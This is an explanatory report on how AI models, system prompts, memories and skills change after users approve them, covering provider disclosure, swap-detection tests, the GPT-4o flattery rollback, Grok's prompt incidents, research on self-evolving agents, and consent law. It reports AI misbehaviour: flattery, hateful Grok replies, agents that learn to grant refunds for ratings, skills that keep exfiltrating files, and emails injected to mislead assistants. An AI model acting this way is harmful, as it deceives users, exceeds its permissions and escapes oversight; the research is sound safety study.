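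A date in the name does not prevent this. In June 2025, Google redirected requests for `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` to the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names for a fixed version | Dated snapshots | Full model IDs, with or without a date | Stable names, which "usually don't change" |
| Names that move | Aliases such as `chat-latest` | Short names for models before Claude 4.6 | Names ending in `-latest`, with two weeks' notice by email |
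| Notice before a fixed name is retired or redirected | Six months for most models, with exceptions | A separate schedule for each model ID | At least two weeks for previews; from none to 29 days in recent changelog entries for stable models |

### What nine providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can follow such changes from public information. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety testing. They applied it to nine companies that offer their own models to developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

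The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

- All nine companies used model names with a version or date.
- Eight kept a public changelog, but only three or four used it to describe changes in how existing models behave. (The paper gives both numbers.)
- Five documented a snapshot that customers could pin.
- Two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias pointed to.
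- Seven published numerical results from safety tests.
- One, Anthropic, identified the exact snapshot it had tested.
- None gave outsiders a way to match a reply to the safety evaluation of the model that produced it.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gave results for systems labeled `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Developers could request `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the report did not connect that snapshot to either label. A software company that chose GPT-5 because of those results could not confirm that they described the model it was using.

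The zero in the last item depends on how strictly one reads the question. Abraham and Bucknall define the test as using public information to match a reply to an evaluation. Anthropic said it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, which has a fixed ID, so a customer could arguably match the two by name. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit because the customer would have to take Anthropic's word that the named model, with the same filters and instructions, produced the reply. They also note that some dangerous-capability results were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

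One person assigned all the scores. The second author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently. Meta's service was partly behind a waiting list, which made some of its practices impossible to check. The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a company secretly changed its models. Many of its sources date from May 2026, before Google's redirections that autumn.

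### How much behavior changes between versions

In an early and much-cited study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that ran directly as code fell from 52 percent to 10 percent, as Chishti and colleagues recount. Much of the fall occurred because the later version surrounded its code with formatting marks that a computer could not run. The model had not necessarily become worse at programming, but software that ran its answers without removing those marks would have stopped working.

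Chishti and colleagues did a newer but very small test. They wrote 25 programming prompts about login functions, checking data and producing structured output, then ran each one three to five times on seven Claude models through Anthropic's website. Results for login and database functions were stable. Structured output was less stable. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in JavaScript when it should have used Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information. Two of the newer models failed tasks that involved processing a list of items.

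Most of these comparisons were between models with different names, so they show what an upgrade can break rather than how often providers change models secretly. The only possible sign of a hidden change came from Sonnet 4, which wrote a database function that passed every test one day and a version that failed a security test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a change in Anthropic's infrastructure. But a model's answers to the same prompt vary, and with so few runs, chance could explain the difference equally well.

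For the mail assistant, a formatting change might stop a draft from being saved. The software company would soon notice this, and a test suite that covers only ordinary tasks would find it. The same tests would not show that a new model is more easily misled by instructions hidden in an email, and this weakness could go unnoticed until someone exploited it.

### Two changes to GPT-4o

Ordinary ChatGPT users noticed two model changes in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name. OpenAI said the update made the model flatter people, reinforce their anger and doubts, and encourage impulsive actions. It began to reverse the update three days later. Automated tests and trials with a sample of users had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly wrong. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects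 to be subtle, and it promised to communicate more about such changes.

Fresh consent would probably not have prevented the harm. OpenAI did not know how the model would behave, so when asking for consent it could accurately have told users only that a new version was available. Better testing might have caught the problem, and the quick reversal limited it.

The second change was public. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models. Many users objected, some because they were attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Those who objected had used both models and knew which one they wanted, so a choice between them was useful in a way that a consent prompt in April would not have been.

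### Testing for a substitute

A company that hosts models can save money by charging for one model and answering some requests with a cheaper one. A single reply rarely reveals the swap, but a large set of replies might. Testing for swaps is difficult because honest hosts also run the same model with different numerical precision, settings and standing instructions, and a good test has to allow for those differences.

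Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a test for models whose weights are public. The customer sends about 200 ordinary prompts to the host, then runs a trusted copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising it finds each reply. Replies consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For a whole reply, the test calculates

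z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the surprisal the model would show on average at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model chooses unlikely tokens. If a reply had a total surprisal of 46 where the model expected 33, with a variance of 16, its score would be 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25.

The customer doesn't know which temperature the host uses, so the test tries values from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the differences that affect every reply equally. The test then counts the replies that still score above 3. If a substitute answers a tenth of the requests, a few of its replies will be unlikely under the claimed model at any temperature.

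To set a limit on strange replies, Mei and colleagues generated batches of replies from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found a number of strange replies that 95 percent of batches did not exceed. They used the highest of these numbers as the limit, which came to between five and eight replies out of 200.

They tried the test on 26 ordinary hosting services for two public models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent, and 23 of the 26 services had rates below 1 percent. To measure detection, they mixed replies from other models into genuine ones. The table shows the share of trials in which the test detected a substitute that answered 10 percent of 200 requests for Qwen3.8-27B.

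| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model that is cheaper to run | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own service | 42% | 0% |

The test is weakest when the substitute is an older release of the same model, the case most like a provider quietly moving a name from one version to another. For long replies from the developer's own service, it detected the swap in at most 7 percent of cases, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised detection on the outside host to 62 percent for short replies and 93 percent for long ones.

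An alarm also doesn't show what changed. One service openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79 percent of trials with short replies and 99 percent with long ones. Services that ran Gemma at very low precision nearly always passed on short replies, but the test flagged them in 2 to 53 percent of trials with long ones. A customer might want to know about these differences, but would be wrong to accuse the service of swapping the model.

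Each test cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a specialized processor. A software company could afford to run it weekly, but at the worst false-alarm rate, it would get three or four false alarms a year.

The main limitation is that the customer needs the claimed model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their leading models, so the mail assistant's maker could not use this test on them. The maker could instead save replies from a snapshot and compare them with new ones later, which is the basic idea of an earlier method called model equality testing. In the trials by Mei and colleagues, an adapted version of that method never detected a 10 percent substitution with 200 requests. Mei and colleagues designed both the comparison and the winning test. The older method may do better when a provider replaces a model completely.

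Contracts may also discourage testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting it, but only Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. The other five forbid using the service to develop competing products. A company testing its own mail assistant would not obviously break such a rule, but an independent research group might hesitate to publish a comparison.

### Who is told, and how long pinning lasts

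Providers tell paying developers about model changes. OpenAI emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire, and Google says it emails developers before moving a `-latest` alias. The office worker is a customer of the software company, so neither message reaches her unless that company passes it on. ChatGPT and similar services deal with users directly, but none of the seven providers in the scorecard that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. A few agents give users some control over the model. Claude Code, for example, lets them set either an alias or a full model name.

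The office worker can't judge a new snapshot, but if the software company moves to another provider, she has good reason to be asked for consent, because a different company would receive her mail.

The software company can protect her by pinning a snapshot of the model and testing each replacement before adopting it. Chishti and colleagues suggest writing down in advance what the model must do, testing each area of risk separately, and blocking any version that falls short. In their example of a programming assistant, database code must pass more than 95 percent of its tests, and a single security violation blocks the update. Separate limits prevent a better average score from hiding a serious failure in one area.

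This works only while the old snapshot is available. OpenAI will shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` after offering it for about 16 months. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks, and its replacement was available for only five of them. A suitable replacement may not exist. After Google told developers to change models in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one replied that an older Gemini preview was the only model that had reliably performed a particular task in their app. Google shut down that preview on 31 March 2026.

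A pinned model can also become unavailable to some customers before its scheduled shutdown. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer reported that Google refused requests for the model from new projects, although Google's documentation still listed a later shutdown date.

Some customers can keep an old model for longer. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service, according to Abraham and Bucknall. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a retired model. If the weights are public, the software company can run the model itself or use a host such as Replicate, which identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. But an old model may have weaknesses that its maker has fixed only in newer ones.

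How a provider handles requests for a retired model determines who chooses the replacement. When OpenAI shuts down a model, requests for it fail. Google said in May 2026 that requests for a retired model on its business cloud platform typically return an error. The assistant then stops working until the software company chooses a replacement, which gives the company an opportunity to tell its users. For several Gemini models, however, Google now automatically redirects requests to a replacement it chooses, so the assistant keeps working. A software company that missed the announcement might not know that the model had changed, even though it had pinned a stable model as Google recommends.

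## Changes to an agent's instructions, memory and skills

A software company can change what its agent does by editing the system prompt, a memory or a skill, even if it pins the model and keeps the same tools. Such an edit needs no new permission, scope or tool definition, so it doesn't set off the consent triggers that work for apps and connected accounts.

### How two words can turn drafting into sending

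When the office worker gives her mail assistant a task, the software combines her request with the system prompt, the tool definitions, and any relevant memories and skills. The model calculates its response from all of this text, so a change to the text can lead to a different tool call even when the weights stay the same.

Suppose her employer shortens one instruction:

- Before: "When a message needs an answer, draft a reply."
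- After: "When a message needs an answer, reply."

The assistant has separate tools for saving drafts and sending messages, and she approved both when she connected her mailbox. The model would normally save a draft under the first instruction but would probably send the message under the second. If she had saved her approval of the sending tool, she would see no prompt before the message was sent.

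The effect of an edit also depends on the model. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report from the developers of a health assistant called Kicker, describes a test of an assistant that could read simulated mailboxes and save drafts. The developers added one block of instructions telling it to accept reasonable offers on the owner's behalf and to report a task as done after drafting, replying or forwarding. They then ran 28 cases five times each, using emails written to mislead the assistant, and counted violations such as unauthorized promises and disclosures. With Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, violations rose from 21 to 39 in 140 runs. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna they rose from zero to one, and with GPT-5.6 Sol they stayed at zero.

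### Grok in May and July 2025

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. On 16 May, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt early on 14 May, according to The Decoder. In February, xAI had blamed a similar change on a former OpenAI employee.

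The May edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said in the statement, quoted by VentureBeat, that the edit broke its policies and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. Users found out from Grok's replies. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

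Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company updated code that supplied Grok's instructions on X. The update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, unexpectedly restored instructions xAI had abandoned, and they stayed in use for 16 hours.

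xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find which lines had caused them. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo hateful views already in a thread. The company said it had removed the old code and reworked the system, and promised to publish the new prompt.

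According to xAI, whose account rests on its own tests, nobody had decided to restore the old instructions. If that is right, a review limited to deliberate prompt edits would have missed the change. PolitiFact reported that xAI had also made a public edit a few days earlier telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

### What published prompts leave out

In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies with public system prompts, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, techyes' repost of an article from The Verge. xAI's prompts are on GitHub, which keeps a dated record of every change to a published file, so outsiders can follow the revisions line by line. After further problems in July, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, could link to the exact change in which xAI told Grok to base its responses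 on "independent analysis".

For some other products, the public depends on people who extract the prompts. *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection, includes prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Readers can compare two copies of a prompt to see whether it changed, but they can't necessarily tell when or why the company changed it.

Even xAI's published record was incomplete. Willison found that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July episode, was missing from it. xAI was updating the files by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. The files are also templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, so other software can fill in parts of the text before the model receives it. The Decoder pointed out that publishing prompts reveals little about Grok's training data or how xAI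 trained it to behave.

A provider's published prompt also doesn't include what a business adds to it. The office worker could read everything the provider publishes and still not learn that her employer had replaced "draft a reply" with "reply".

### Who changes the text

| Who makes the change | Example in the mail assistant | Who knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Adds a rule about political topics | The provider |
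| The software company or employer | Replaces "draft a reply" with "reply" | The company or employer |
| The user | Asks for shorter answers | The user |
| The agent | Saves "urgent messages don't need confirmation" | Possibly nobody |

A user who changes an instruction herself has already made a choice, so asking her to confirm it adds little unless the change has consequences she may not expect. An agent's own edits are harder to classify because they often start with something the user said. For example, she might praise the agent for handling an urgent message quickly, and the agent might then save a rule that covers every future urgent message.

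Outsiders can also influence what an agent saves. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that pass from an email into an agent's memory. It warns that routine upkeep of memories can change who they are attributed to and what they may be used for. For example, an agent condensing its notes could drop the source of a supplier's request to send invoices to a new address, and the request could later look like the user's instruction.

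A learned skill can give an agent a new use for an old tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email, which its designers never intended. If the agent already has permission to send messages, the skill requires no new approval.

Users may also find it hard to undo what an agent has saved. The Kicker developers deleted a travel itinerary from an assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone. It reappeared eleven minutes later, apparently because the software had extracted it again from the original messages or the conversation history. The test did not use the software's more thorough way to forget a subject.

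### What happens after agents learn from experience

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and saved strategies from them. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without the saved strategies. With no change to the agent's weights, the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 percent and raised the share of harmful requests it carried out from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

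Another experiment simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent's safety every ten rounds. The agent behaved safely until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. One remembered conversation may therefore affect an agent's safety more than dozens of others.

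*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in seven models that had saved experience only from harmless tasks. All seven then carried out harmful requests more often on each of three sets of tests. On one set for web agents, the rate rose from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o. Saved experience mostly describes how to finish a task, not when to refuse one. Adding memories of refusals reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse harmless requests more often.

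Newer models have shown related problems. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants built on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna on everyday tasks. Each assistant could edit its instructions, memory procedures or skills, and was compared with a matching assistant that could not. Across all tasks, the self-editing assistants failed safety checks in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent), while the matching assistants failed in 833 (24 percent).

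Das and colleagues also report a much larger difference, 43.9 percent against zero, but they had searched for cases in which the twin stayed safe. They also revised the tasks behind the smaller difference to provoke failures, so neither figure is an estimate for daily use. The individual edits are still informative. Some edits turned urgency into permission to skip confirmation. In one assistant, a rewritten tool removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

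Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested whether skills can carry harm into a new session. They paired four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with several methods of learning skills in 21 combinations, all running on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent alternated between malicious and ordinary tasks. Mao and colleagues then deleted everything except its skills and gave it three new ordinary tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a project so that it sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files again.

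When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with ordinary ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent. This is consistent with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, who measured how agents respond to harmful requests. Ordinary experience seems to make agents more likely to carry out such requests, but rarely causes harm in ordinary work. The office worker's assistant faces both problems, because anyone can email her a harmful request.

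### Why the length of an edit says little about its effect

An instruction's effect depends on which actions it governs, and the number of changed words doesn't measure that. A system that asked for consent only after large edits would miss the change from "draft a reply" to "reply" but interrupt the office worker over a complete rewrite of the assistant's advice on tone.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by replacing saved experience with an equal amount of extra description in the system prompt. GPT-4o carried out 51 percent of the harmful requests for web agents with the saved experience and 38 percent with the extra description, almost the same as the original 37 percent.

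More elaborate measures of text can also miss harmful changes. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite skills written by experts, without telling them whether the changes helped. On one benchmark, the task completion rate of agents using the rewritten skills was 7.1 percentage points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. The researchers also measured how close the wording had come to what each model would write without the expert's help. That distance barely changed after the fifth rewrite, while performance kept falling. A skill can lose the one command a task depends on while the rest of its text stays much the same.

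An agent can become unsafe even if no one edits it. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models optimize programs that check permissions. Some programs saved an earlier permission decision to avoid checking again, which was safe under the original rules. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission, and the unchanged programs kept acting on the old decision. In 22 of 48 trials, a system that chose programs by their old test scores kept running an unsafe one, although a correct version was available each time. Similarly, *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that operators routinely replace the model behind an agent's memory, so a harmless note written for one model may affect its successor differently.

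### Whether an edit to instructions should require fresh consent

The case for asking again is that instructions determine how the agent uses every power the person has approved. The office worker may have accepted the sending tool only because her employer told her the assistant would just write drafts. Removing that limit changes what she agreed to more than many new tools would, and she can judge the change without technical knowledge.

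But most edits are nothing like this, and there are many of them. If each memory needed approval, an assistant that saved one after each of 20 daily tasks would produce 20 requests a day. Guo and colleagues note that skills also need rewriting when tools change, when they move to a new project or when another model uses them. Zhang and Zhang therefore ask whether the changed text can influence a protected action, rather than whether any text has changed. Their test would exempt information used for a single answer, but it would exempt few edits to a system prompt, because the model receives the whole prompt before choosing any action.

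Many harmful edits would also look harmless in a consent prompt. Few users would object to an instruction to reflect the tone of a post, and xAI needed experiments to find out what that line did. Testing before adoption suits such edits better than asking for consent. The procedure in *Safe Personal RSI* keeps the old instructions unless the new ones pass both safety and usefulness checks. It rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt two deliberately risky edits. Eight of the rejections involved GPT-5.6 Sol, although the edits caused at most one violation in 140 runs with that model. Most of those eight rejections were for failing the usefulness check.

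Software can also check what an agent writes for itself. Mao and colleagues built a system that inspects each skill when the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. In tests on one agent, the system reduced the harm rate in new sessions from 21.3 to 4.0 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed in those sessions also fell, from 53.3 to 40.7 percent. A version designed to preserve more useful steps had a harm rate of 5.3 percent and completed 52.0 percent of the tasks.

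Fresh consent is easiest to justify for the few edits that remove a limit the person relied on, such as an instruction to save drafts, to ask before acting or to write only to coworkers. A check of the text alone may miss those edits, and the company making them has a reason to call them minor. A limit on what the assistant is permitted to do would be more reliable, because it would apply no matter who edited the instructions. Such a limit would not have stopped Grok in July, because xAI had already allowed it to post replies.

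## What law and regulators require when an approved system changes

Technical limits can control what an agent does with a person's account, but not what a company does with the data it receives. They also can't establish whether a changed product is safe enough to stay on sale. Separate areas of law cover these matters. Privacy and consumer law determine when a company must ask a person to consent again, while product safety law determines when a changed product needs a new assessment, which can happen without its users knowing.

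### New purposes under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and consent is one of the six it allows. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" under Article 4(11), and must be given for one or more specific purposes under Article 6.

The European Data Protection Board, a body of EU privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that a company relying on consent must ask again if it changes its purpose for using personal data or adds another. In the board's example, a cable television network has its subscribers' consent to use their viewing habits to suggest films, then decides to let other companies use those habits for targeted advertising. The network needs new consent, even though it collects no new data.

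One consent can cover several operations that serve the same purpose, so replacing the model behind the mail assistant would not normally require a new request. But consent is no longer valid if the processing operations "change or evolve considerably", and the EDPB doesn't define "considerably". If the assistant began sending messages as well as drafting them, the company could argue that the purpose was still to help with correspondence. The office worker could answer that the assistant now shares her information with other people before she checks the message.

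Companies can't easily avoid asking for consent again by describing their purpose broadly at the start. EU regulators usually consider purposes such as "improving users' experience" or "future research" too vague unless the company gives more detail.

The GDPR also restricts how a company can ask:

- Silence, a pre-ticked box or continued use of a service does not count as consent. A company can't update its terms and treat everyone who keeps using the product as having agreed.
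- The company must offer a separate choice for each purpose.
- People must be able to refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. The EDPB describes an app that works less well after a user withdraws access to motion data the app didn't need. In the board's view, her consent was never valid.
- The company must be able to prove that the person consented. The EDPB suggests keeping a copy of what the person saw at the time, which would also give the company something to compare with later changes.

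The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent, but in guidelines still listed on its website in July 2026, the European Data Protection Board recommends renewing consent at appropriate intervals. The board also says companies have a duty to tackle the fatigue that frequent requests cause. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, partly to reduce cookie prompts.

### Data uses that don't depend on consent

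The office worker's approval of her assistant may not count as consent under the GDPR. The EDPB says consent should not be the legal basis for most data processing at work, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. If her employer started searching her mail for complaints about staff, asking her to click "accept" would probably not make the search lawful. The employer would need another legal basis and have to tell her about the new purpose.

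Consent may not be the legal basis either when someone buys a mail assistant for private use. The company can rely on its contract with her for any processing it needs to provide the service. Article 6(4) then allows some new uses of her data if they are compatible with the original purpose. Article 13(3) requires the company to inform her first, but she might expect it to ask for her consent again.

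A company that asked for consent can't switch to another legal basis when consent becomes inconvenient. If the person withdraws consent, the company has to stop the processing that depended on it.

The rules for a change of supplier are weaker than the office worker might want. A consent request must name every company that will rely on the consent for its own purposes, but it need not name processors, which handle data on another company's behalf. Model providers are often processors, so the software company could send her mail to a different provider without asking her again. It would have to disclose who receives her data, but it could list the recipients by category instead of by name.

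### Quiet changes to terms in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. In the FTC's view, a company that collects a person's data under one promise can't later apply looser terms to that data unless that person agrees.

The FTC took this position in 2004 against Gateway Learning, the company behind the "Hooked on Phonics" reading program. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information without their consent. According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the FTC charged it with changing that policy, without notice or consent, so it could share the data. The settlement required Gateway to get customers' active agreement before applying a material policy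 change to information it already held.

In Facebook's case, the product changed as well as its terms. The FTC alleged that a 2009 redesign made public some information that users had set to private, such as their friend lists. The 2012 final order required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their privacy settings allowed.

In a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*, the FTC applied the same reasoning to AI. It warned that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024), a law firm's summary, concludes that a company needs prominent notice or consent for such a change.

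These three precedents have different legal force today. Gateway's order bound only Gateway, and since FTC orders of that kind normally last 20 years, it should have expired in 2024. The FTC replaced Facebook's order with a stricter one in 2020, after the company agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations. The 2024 post gives the agency's views and creates no new duty. The FTC can still bring similar cases under Section 5, whether or not the post remains its policy.

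The FTC's approach depends heavily on what the company promised at the start. If the original terms clearly allowed AI training, the company does not change them retroactively when it begins to train. This gives companies a reason to write broad terms, though the GDPR's rule on specific purposes limits how broad they can be. A clear promise can also protect an agent's user. If the maker had advertised that the mail assistant never sends a message without asking, quietly removing that safeguard could be deceptive even if the company did nothing new with the user's data.

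### Contracts made by an agent

An agent can also commit a person to a contract. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" took part in forming it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions or the resulting terms.

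Neither statute provides that an approval ends when an agent's model, tools or instructions change. Suppose a self-employed designer approves an assistant that answers customers' questions, and an update then lets it accept offers. If it agrees to a price she would have refused, a court would have to decide whether the agreement is attributable to her. The customer could argue that the designer chose the assistant and put it to work, and she could respond that the update gave it a power she had never approved. The same dispute could follow from an edit like the one in the Kicker test, which told an assistant to accept reasonable offers on its owner's behalf.

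The Uniform Act lets people avoid the effects of some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct the mistake. This would not clearly help the designer, because her own assistant made the mistake.

Under E-SIGN, a company needs a consumer's consent to send electronically any information that a law requires it to provide in writing. If the company later changes the hardware or software needed to read those records, it must obtain consent again only if the change creates a material risk that the consumer will be unable to open or keep them, so most software updates don't require new consent.

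### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in other products. Before selling such a system, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment. This checks for compliance with the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

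Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

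Planned changes are therefore exempt. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 provides that changes to the system or its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment.

For recruiting tools and most other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The changed system doesn't need approval from an outside body or from the people it affects.

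*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), applies the definition to changes in a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Only the first change gets a fairly clear answer.

| Change to the recruiting tool | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The employer also uses it for promotions, adds staff records and has it analyze videos | Probably, if the first assessment did not anticipate this |
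| The employer uses it for every advertised job | Unclear; it affects more people but has no new function |
| The employer retrains it on the past year's applications | Unclear; accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The employer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear; the risks may change although the code does not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

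CERRE points out that providers can choose how much to include in the first assessment. A broad assessment leaves more room for later changes, as a broad permission does for an Android app. But adding a permission takes an app developer almost no effort, while a provider has to assess and document in advance the changes it wants to make later.

A planned change to one system can still make another perform worse. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery, and others use that estimate to advise on anesthesia and to decide when to alert nurses. The first system's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The other systems then receive scores unlike those they were tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has changed them. Agents that depend on tools from several suppliers have the same problem.

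A CERRE paper suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor changes amounts to a substantial modification, but recommends that routine updates otherwise stay outside the rules. Companies that would benefit from that recommendation, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. CERRE says the paper's author alone is responsible for its conclusions.

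### General-purpose agents and the AI Act

An ordinary mail assistant is not a high-risk system, so it has no initial assessment to compare a later version against. It can become high-risk if someone gives it a new purpose. If the office worker's employer set it up to rank staff for promotion, Article 25 would make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with a duty to assess it, even if the software had not changed.

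The law is less clear when the purpose changes gradually. CERRE gives the example of HR staff who use a general assistant to summarize applications but still rank the candidates themselves. An agent might also start comparing candidates on its own while pursuing a broader task. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to that case because nobody decided to use the agent for recruitment.

Under one part of the AI Act, a provider that tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions before release generally needs the informed consent of the people involved and a registered test plan. Many AI companies test updates by sending some users' requests to a new version. According to CERRE, such a trial could count as either research on the new version or deployment of a modified system, and guidance has not yet settled which rules apply.

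### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of uses, such as recruiting tools. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the definition of substantial modification.

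Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore avoid the high-risk rules by leaving an old recruiting tool unchanged. This gives the vendor a reason to delay improvements or to describe a major change as minor.

### The compute threshold for modified models

Under separate guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, an indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute (the amount of calculation) used to train the original model.

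If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵. Most companies that adapt a model use far less, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases above the threshold as exceptional. A company that crosses the threshold must fulfill the provider's duties only for its own modification.

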